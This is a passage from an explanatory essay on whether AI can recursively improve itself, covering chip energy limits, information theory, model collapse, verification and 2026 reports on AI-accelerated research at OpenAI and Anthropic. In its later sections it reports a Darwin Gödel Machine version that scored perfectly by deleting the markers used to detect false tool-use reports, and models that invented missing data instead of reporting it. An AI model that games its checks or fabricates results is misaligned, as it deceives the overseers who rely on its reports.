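Energy is a more useful comparison. The H100 draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer erases at least 16 bits if the computer doesn't keep the inputs, and the gates inside an ordinary multiplier erase many more. The table shows how the gap shrinks as more bits are erased. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps doubling every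 2.7 years, the recent pace for graphics chips.

| Bits erased per operation | H100's energy use as a multiple of the minimum | Doublings left | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million | 28 | 75 |
| 16 | 15 million | 24 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 18 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 15 | 39 |

The rows with thousands of bits are closest to how present chips work. Better circuits could erase fewer bits, and a reversible computer could use even less energy than the minimum for erasing 16 bits. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but they save the most energy when they run slowly, so a fast computer would need many more of them.

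### The limit of present silicon technology

Long before chips reach Landauer's bound, they will probably reach the limit of the technology that manufacturers use now. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate it. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors.) They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

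E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The first part is the energy used to switch the transistors. Ho and colleagues assumed that a reliable transistor needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch, and that an operation on 4-bit numbers needs 30 to 3,000 switches. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between them. The team also considered the current that leaks through idle transistors, but found it too small to matter in most cases.

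Moving data through wires can take far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from the computer's main memory takes about 5. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Shrinking transistors doesn't help much, since the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire at a given voltage hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage helps a great deal, because the energy depends on its square. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy by a factor of 49, but at such low voltages transistors leak more and become hard to switch off.

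Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assumed that a 16-bit operation costs 16 times as much, which puts the limit at 207 times the efficiency of the H100, or 7.7 doublings. At the recent pace, chips would reach it in about 21 years. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. (They also put Landauer's minimum at 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but this makes little difference next to their wide ranges.)

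Newer chips have used up some of this room. By Nvidia's published figures, its later B200 does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at 1,000 watts. That makes it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and puts it about 130 times below the limit. On 4-bit numbers, the B200 is only four times as fast as on 16-bit ones, where Ho and colleagues' rule predicts sixteen, so it is still about 520 times below the limit. The remaining room is therefore about seven doublings for 16-bit arithmetic and nine for 4-bit.

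The estimate does not cover reversible circuits, chips that compute with light, or designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. A new technology could exceed the limit, but Kurzweil's law is no guarantee that one will be ready in time.

### Heat, power and factories

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The H100 releases 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times the figure for a kitchen hotplate. Stacking chips would shorten the wires but make cooling harder. If a block of circuits doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold and its surface only fourfold, so each square centimetre of surface has to release twice as much heat. Engineers can spread the circuits out instead, but signals then take longer to arrive and the wires use more energy.

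The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw around a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Carrying that heat away with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 24 tonnes of water every second. That is a large engineering job, but power stations already remove comparable amounts of heat.

Supplying much more power would be harder. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, or 3,500 times as much as one of these one-gigawatt data centres uses. If all of it powered chips at the silicon limit, they would provide about 450,000 times (3,500 × 130) as much computing as one such data centre full of B200s, which is only 19 doublings. At one doubling a year, growth would reach that limit in less than two decades, and sooner if the doublings became shorter. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply,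 but using all of it would add only another 16 doublings.

The price of electricity could also limit computing. Ho and colleagues compared the H100 chip's price in 2023, about $30,000, with the roughly $3,000 of electricity needed to run it for five years. If the price of chips fell tenfold and their efficiency stayed the same, the electricity would cost as much as the chip. Further cuts in chip prices could then at most halve the total cost.

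Factories also take time to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A better chip design may also need new production machines, which other companies have to build first. But a company with enough money, workers and equipment can build ten factories at once, so construction time delays growth without setting a fixed limit on it. By contrast, better software can run on existing chips the day it is finished.

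Jafari and colleagues treat power, cooling and data bandwidth as caps that can rule out a mathematical singularity, and suggest that operators could impose such caps deliberately. The argument holds if every gain in ability needs some minimum amount of computing. A fixed power supply then allows only a limited number of gains a day, although each gain could still be large.

### Does growth have to stop near human level?

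Physics rules out infinite growth in computing. A region of fixed size and energy can hold only so many bits and change them only so fast, and nobody can travel faster than light to reach more matter. Even if a civilisation spread in all directions at that speed, the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential growth. Ord adds that the Sun is only one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so a machine that used up the solar system's resources would have to wait a long time for more.

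The laws of physics rule out a mathematical singularity in operations per second, memory or energy, though not in a measure such as the average number of tasks completed per mistake. This has little bearing on a technological singularity, which doesn't need infinite growth.

These limits also don't suggest that growth must stop near human level. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million of them. Signals in the brain's fastest nerve fibres travel at around 100 metres a second, about a three-millionth of the speed of light. A brain is also limited by the size of the skull and the energy a person can get from food, while a data centre has neither limit.

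A machine can surpass a brain without being more energy-efficient, because it can use far more power. Still, efficiency gives the best case for a ceiling near human level. One common but very rough estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule. That is about 35 times the H100's efficiency and one-sixth of Ho and colleagues' limit for silicon. If the estimate is right, present technology may never be much more efficient than a brain.

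The hardware, the learning method or the training data could stop progress far below the limits set by physics, and Ord adds that a weakness in the first machine could stall it even earlier. He still thinks ability might level off many orders of magnitude above its starting point. The laws of physics allow that, but they equally allow progress to end just above human level for some other reason.

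### What better algorithms can add

Even if computing power reaches a physical limit, people and machines can do more with it by finding better algorithms. For example, a computer that sorts a billion names alphabetically by comparing every name with every other needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, which take 16 years at a billion comparisons a second. If it sorts small groups and then merges them, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, which take half a minute. Changing the method saves as much time as doubling the computer's speed 24 times, and it needs no new hardware.

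But the gain can't be repeated. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs can reliably sort a billion names in fewer than about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ comparisons. Merging is already within a few percent of that limit, so an AI could hardly improve on it.

For some tasks, a better algorithm can't replace missing facts. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for instance, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

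Nobody knows the minimum amount of computing required for most useful tasks, including designing a better AI. Another improvement as large as the one in sorting may be possible, or present methods may already be close to the best.

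## Can a system improve itself without outside information?

A computer can find a faster way to sort names without learning anything new about the world, but it can't forecast tomorrow's weather without measurements. Two theorems make this difference exact. Neither proves that a machine cut off from the world could never improve itself, although people sometimes cite them for that claim.

### Processing a message

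The mutual information between two things, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad line that reverses one report in ten. The report reduces the listener's uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the toss and the report is 0.53 bits.

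The data processing inequality covers whatever she does next. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here X is the toss, Y is the report, and Z is the result of any calculation on the report. No such calculation can give more than 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A second report would add information, because the line's errors are independent each time, but it would be new input rather than a calculation on the first report.

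The theorem implies that a self-improving machine cannot learn more about the world from a fixed collection of data than the data contain. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate either recovers the digits from traces left in the blurred image or guesses them from other plates in its training data.

The theorem doesn't limit how much of that information a machine manages to use. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give an example that amounts to a row of n boxes, one of which holds a prize. With 1,024 boxes, the prize's position is worth 10 bits, and the row contains all 10 from the start. A searcher who opens b of the boxes gets, on average,

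log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. That is 2.8 bits after 256 boxes and 5.5 after 512. More work brings out more of the information, although nothing in the row has changed.

### Rewriting without input

The other theorem concerns algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has very little, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

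Suppose a program P₀ rewrites itself as P₁, which rewrites itself as P₂, and so on, with no input and no random numbers. Anyone who has P₀ can recreate Pₙ by running P₀ and stopping after n rewrites. The only extra information they need is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. So, writing K for algorithmic information,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + a few bits.

The few bits cover the instruction to stop and a marker for where the number ends. The marker's length grows very slowly with n. A million rewrites can add about 20 bits and a billion about 30, which is less than four letters of ordinary text.

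This bound comes from the programmer Matt Mahoney, who announced what he called a "rather trivial" self-improving program in *A model of RSI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list in September 2008. One participant replied that the rewriting was an illusion, because a program solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also keeps changing the contents of its memory, and nobody would say it had become a new program. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) and infers that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice.

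A system cannot gain knowledge without outside information, if knowledge means facts that its program did not already imply. A short program without input could never produce the Lima telephone directory in any useful sense. It could eventually print the directory by listing every possible text, but the number needed to identify the right text would be about as long as the directory.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules

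Algorithmic information is a poor measure of skill, since random noise has the most of it. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a universe that a 500-bit program could generate. The universe's whole history, including the evolution of any minds, would add almost nothing to those 500 bits. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* argues that a machine that can simulate a better machine gains no complexity by building it, but the real one may run far faster than the simulation.

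A short program could play Go perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, if it had vastly more time than the universe has existed. Perfect play therefore contains hardly more algorithmic information than the rules, and the only difficulty is computing it.

AlphaGo Zero found a good approximation in three days. For each position, its neural network calculated a probability for every possible move and estimated who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations before each move, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated through 4.9 million games. The resulting program won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol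 in 2016.

Both theorems hold throughout training. If the random numbers used in training come from a short seed, anyone with the rules, the training program and the seed can recreate the network after any number of rounds. A million rounds therefore add about 20 bits of algorithmic information, which is what it takes to specify the number of rounds, even though they take the program from random moves to superhuman play.

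The rules of the game corrected the network's errors, because a network that overrated its position lost. The rules also limited what it could learn. No amount of self-play would have revealed Lee Sedol's name, or whether players in Seoul count the score the same way. Improvement also stops once play is perfect, as it has in checkers, which researchers have solved.

A system has to get facts about the world from outside itself, so, as Ord noted, even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes a system that continually rewrites small parts of itself based on what it observes, and acknowledges that the rewrites would be useless if the system received too little input.

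### Training on one's own output

Most text has no final score, so if a language model writes a thousand articles and its successor learns from them, nothing in the process marks the false ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeated this for several generations with a small language model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found "irreversible defects" in which rare events disappeared from the models' output and their behaviour became much narrower. In one of their examples, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits.

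A bag of 100 marbles, one of them green, shows why rare things disappear first. Someone draws a marble 100 times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, then fills a new bag with marbles of the colours noted. There is a 37 percent chance that the green marble is never drawn, in which case no later bag can contain one. Zenil and colleagues measure the variety in the bag by the chance that two draws differ in colour. If each new bag is based on N draws, this chance falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation. With 100 draws it halves in 69 generations, and with a million draws it takes almost 700,000.

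*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, or training may not find the best version of the model, and more samples fix neither problem.

In the marble example, keeping the first bag would prevent the collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this idea in 2024. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous data. If the new data are added to the old instead, the nth generation adds at most about 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

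Later work broadly supports this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, again in a simplified setting, and that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that the quality of the first model and the size of later samples also matter.

*Context Collapse* also describes a result that seems to contradict this, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic (model-generated) data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But researchers use "collapse" for different failures. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the word whenever a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model can collapse in this sense and still be better than its predecessor,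 which is the comparison that matters for self-improvement.

Loops that do more than imitate can still go wrong. In R-Zero, a system from 2025, one copy of a language model sets mathematics problems and another learns to solve them, with the most common answer treated as correct. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports a 15-round run of R-Zero in which accuracy on separate problems with known answers peaked in round 4 and then declined. None of four measures that engineers use to monitor such a loop from inside, including the variety of the model's wording, showed the decline. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a similar rise and collapse in two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, with the collapse too sudden for anyone to intervene once it had begun. The paper includes only one run from another family of models and does not claim that all self-training ends this way.

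Selecting which synthetic examples to train on helps a great deal. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic examples were much better training material than unchecked ones, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a strong outside labeller to answer each new question and keeps all the earlier data. It also starts every round from the same base model, so that faults in one version's weights do not pass to the next.

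A check can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that choosing synthetic data for its resemblance to a small local sample removes variety that the next generation of models needs. For example, a hospital that kept only synthetic records resembling those of its own few hundred patients would gradually lose records of rare diseases.

### Zenil's argument

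Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information at King's College London, published the first version of his argument in January 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, interprets it as an impossibility result, meaning that a language model that trains itself can't improve without limit unless it keeps receiving outside signal or builds symbolic models. The current version of Zenil's argument, written with two co-authors, is more careful.

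It rests on a short calculation. Let Q be the current model, treated as a set of probabilities for every possible text, and let R be its successor. If R learns only to predict texts that Q writes, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's own writing, which R can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy, which changes nothing. Imperfect self-imitation drifts like the marbles, and the drift is an improvement only if something other than imitation determines its direction.

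The calculation assumes that the successor is trained only to imitate, has unlimited text to learn from, and can represent Q exactly, and that its training succeeds completely. Relaxing the last three assumptions allows the successor to differ from Q, but gives no reason to expect it to be better.

The new version also corrects two claims that were too strong. One was that the share of outside data must not shrink towards zero. Suppose real data make up half of one generation's training material, a third of the next, then a quarter, and so on. In the paper's model, 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error eventually vanishes. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains forever. Whether the error vanishes depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit, much as Ord's test for a mathematical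 singularity depends on the sum of the generation times. The other correction is that a preference for short programs does not let a system get around the data processing inequality.

In the paper's experiment, 48 hidden rules each generated a sequence of bits. For each sequence, three loops started from the same eight bits, searched for programs that fit them, and added one bit of evidence in each of 14 cycles.

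| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true bit at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true bit where the loop was least certain | 100% | 100% |

All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a consistency check would not have distinguished the loop that learned nothing from the two that succeeded. Choosing the questions well also cut the average number of cycles to recovery from 7.25 to 5.04.

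This is good evidence that outside information helps, though the result is not surprising because two of the loops received parts of the answer. It is weaker evidence for the paper's other recommendation, "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them, because all three loops searched through explicit programs, including the one that failed.

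A separate comparison is meant to support that recommendation. After seeing 16 bits of a sequence, a small neural network predicted 54 percent of the next 64 correctly, barely better than chance. An equal-weight average of all the programs that fitted the 16 bits got 75 percent. A version that favoured short programs, the approach Zenil has spent years developing, got 65 percent. But the network had only the 16 bits to learn from, while the list of candidate programs already included the right one.

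The most obvious objection is that few serious systems only imitate themselves. Most run code, play games to the end or compare answers, and train on what succeeds. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and say that a neural network that builds and tests explicit models meets their requirement, whatever its architecture. This position is reasonable but much weaker than their subtitle's claim that the singularity is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis. They give no date or probability for a singularity. They make a strong case for an independent check, but not for requiring the models to be symbolic, unless almost any testable hypothesis counts as symbolic.

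### Checking and producing

An independent check is useful because recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When the numbers have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

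A model that rarely solves a kind of problem can become good at it if a reliable checker picks out its correct answers. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, then 500 independent attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one correct answer, which the checker can identify. Engineers can train the next model on these answers so that it succeeds more often and can attempt harder problems.

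Programmers get such a signal by running code against tests, and mathematicians by having a program check every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Both methods compute consequences that were already fixed, so they add no new facts about nature, but they don't copy the model's mistakes. Toolmakers needed the same independence from a reference. An experiment does add new facts, but only if it is actually carried out. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, seven leading models had to complete research tasks for which the data were missing, and all seven invented data instead of reporting the problem.

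Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system could use to improve itself, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest with the signals at the top and weakens down the ranking. They also cite experiments in which language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly failed to correct it and sometimes made it worse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the scores a model gives itself as inherently biased and unstable.

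When right answers are rare, many of the answers a good checker accepts can still be wrong. Suppose one answer in a hundred is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so almost half of the next model's training answers are wrong. Harder problems make this worse, because the proportion of right answers falls while the checker's error rate stays the same.

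Tom Schaul, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that an agent in a closed system could still master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. The game of Go met all three conditions. The hard part is finding feedback that good for tasks such as choosing a research topic.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each published result. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

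About 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers depend on the model's reasoning and whatever review people have had time for. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version could contain problems.

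A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17. Checking the solution took about a fifth as long as finding it, even including the time spent translating the argument into a form a computer could read.

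Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended problem and whether the result is new. As of early October, independent mathematicians had not confirmed OpenAI's main claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem about the limits of approximate computation. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's name or its prompts. The panel had urged companies to publish such details, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

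The release is strong evidence that a model can produce more mathematics than people can readily check. If the formalised proofs hold up, they are also good training material for the next model, which is unlikely to learn false steps from them. But proving theorems does not by itself improve the prover, and most of what people want from AI has no equivalent of Lean to check it.

### What logic forbids

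The ideal self-improving machine would accept a change only after proving that it was an improvement. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes such a design, the Gödel machine, which searches for these proofs and can rewrite all of its own code, including the code that runs the search. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the proof must also cover all later rewrites, which makes it extremely hard to find.

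No program can decide correctly in every case whether a change is an improvement. For any program A, we can write a new version of a machine that first runs A and then, if A finishes, does the machine's job better than before. The new version is an improvement only if A finishes. A program that always recognized improvements could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs share or all lack. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for self-improving programs.

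A machine also faces an obstacle in proving that its successor's reasoning is sound. Suppose it acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms, and designs a successor to do the same. To rely on any proof the successor might produce, it must prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

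Both results concern guarantees that cover every case. A machine can still prove that one particular new sorting routine is correct and faster than the old one, or try a change and see what happens.

### Trial and error

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read and edit files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own software, and tests the new version on programming problems. The archive keeps any version that still works, even a weak one, because a weak version sometimes leads to better ones.

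After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included improving the editing tools and comparing several attempted solutions. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because skill at editing code helps an agent edit its own. But the language model and the rules for choosing and testing agents stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues note that the system still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

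Trial and error avoids the limits from logic because it does not need an answer for every possible program. The system runs each program for a limited time and rejects it if it has not finished. This method rejects some good changes and accepts some bad ones. If a change causes a failure in one task out of a thousand, a test on 100 tasks misses it 90 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure for each new version.

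Choosing the best of many tested versions also rewards luck. Suppose that 100 versions would each solve half of all problems in the long run. On a test of 100 problems, the top scorer will typically get about 62 percent. The apparent gain of 12 points disappears on new problems, which someone has to supply.

A system that can change its own software may also learn to pass the test without doing the job. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine once set it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers' software used to detect false reports. The developers noticed because they could read the code and the logs, which were not part of the score the system was trying to raise.

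## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools but not the language model inside it. AI companies now use each model to help build the next one. The models prepare training data, write training code and run the experiments used to decide how to train a successor. People still direct this work, but if the models' help shortens the generation time or makes each new model a bigger improvement on the last, Good's loop has started in a weak form.

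Public benchmarks cannot show whether AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. Reproducing papers is part of a researcher's job, but a company could automate it and still take just as long to finish its next model. Only the companies have the records that could settle the question, so most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which profit when investors and customers believe that progress is fast.

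### Who does the research now?

By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), "led" means only that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks counted ran without a person. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure is too high if Claude overrates its own work.

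OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a second report with the same title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

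The results vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Share completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
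| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

How much time this saves depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails. At March's success rate, she spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, only slightly less than without the agent. At October's rate, she spends 2.1 hours and works 1.4 times as fast. But if checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent slows her down even at October's rate.

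OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved. If they began handing over harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the success rates. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median researcher used about $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, based on OpenAI's prices to customers rather than its own costs. Each day, agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure what goes into research, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that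 more activity does not by itself mean faster science.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40 percent of the team's members and 30 percent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person 1.7 times as productive. If people duplicate each other's work and output rises only with the square root of their number, the figure is 1.3. These answers are only opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a far smaller gain than the elevenfold rise in agents' working time.

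The main ideas still come mostly from people. When OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model of September 2026, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas to people.

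### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most informative measurement comes from METR, which also devised the time horizon. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They looked at benchmark results, staffing and the computing power used to train models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free during the work.

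METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It measured improvement in points gained per year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The result depends on which models and methods go into the comparison.

| Comparison | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
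| The same data with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026 and less in late 2025.

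If that guess is right, AI's effect was smaller than the headline figure. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have moved at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.1 for its upper figure of 3.

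Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that does not make people better at judging their own speed.

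A more serious doubt is that the old pace, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, may have been unusually slow, as METR itself noted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index and has now drawn level, so the steeper line might partly show one company catching up. Catching up is easier than leading, and it ends once the gap closes. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, though METR also considered another, that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

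OpenAI's own figures show less acceleration. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the index. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, estimates that the leading models of all companies have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's. The comparison is crude, because the two rates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods, but it gives no sign of a doubling.

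The case for a doubling depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

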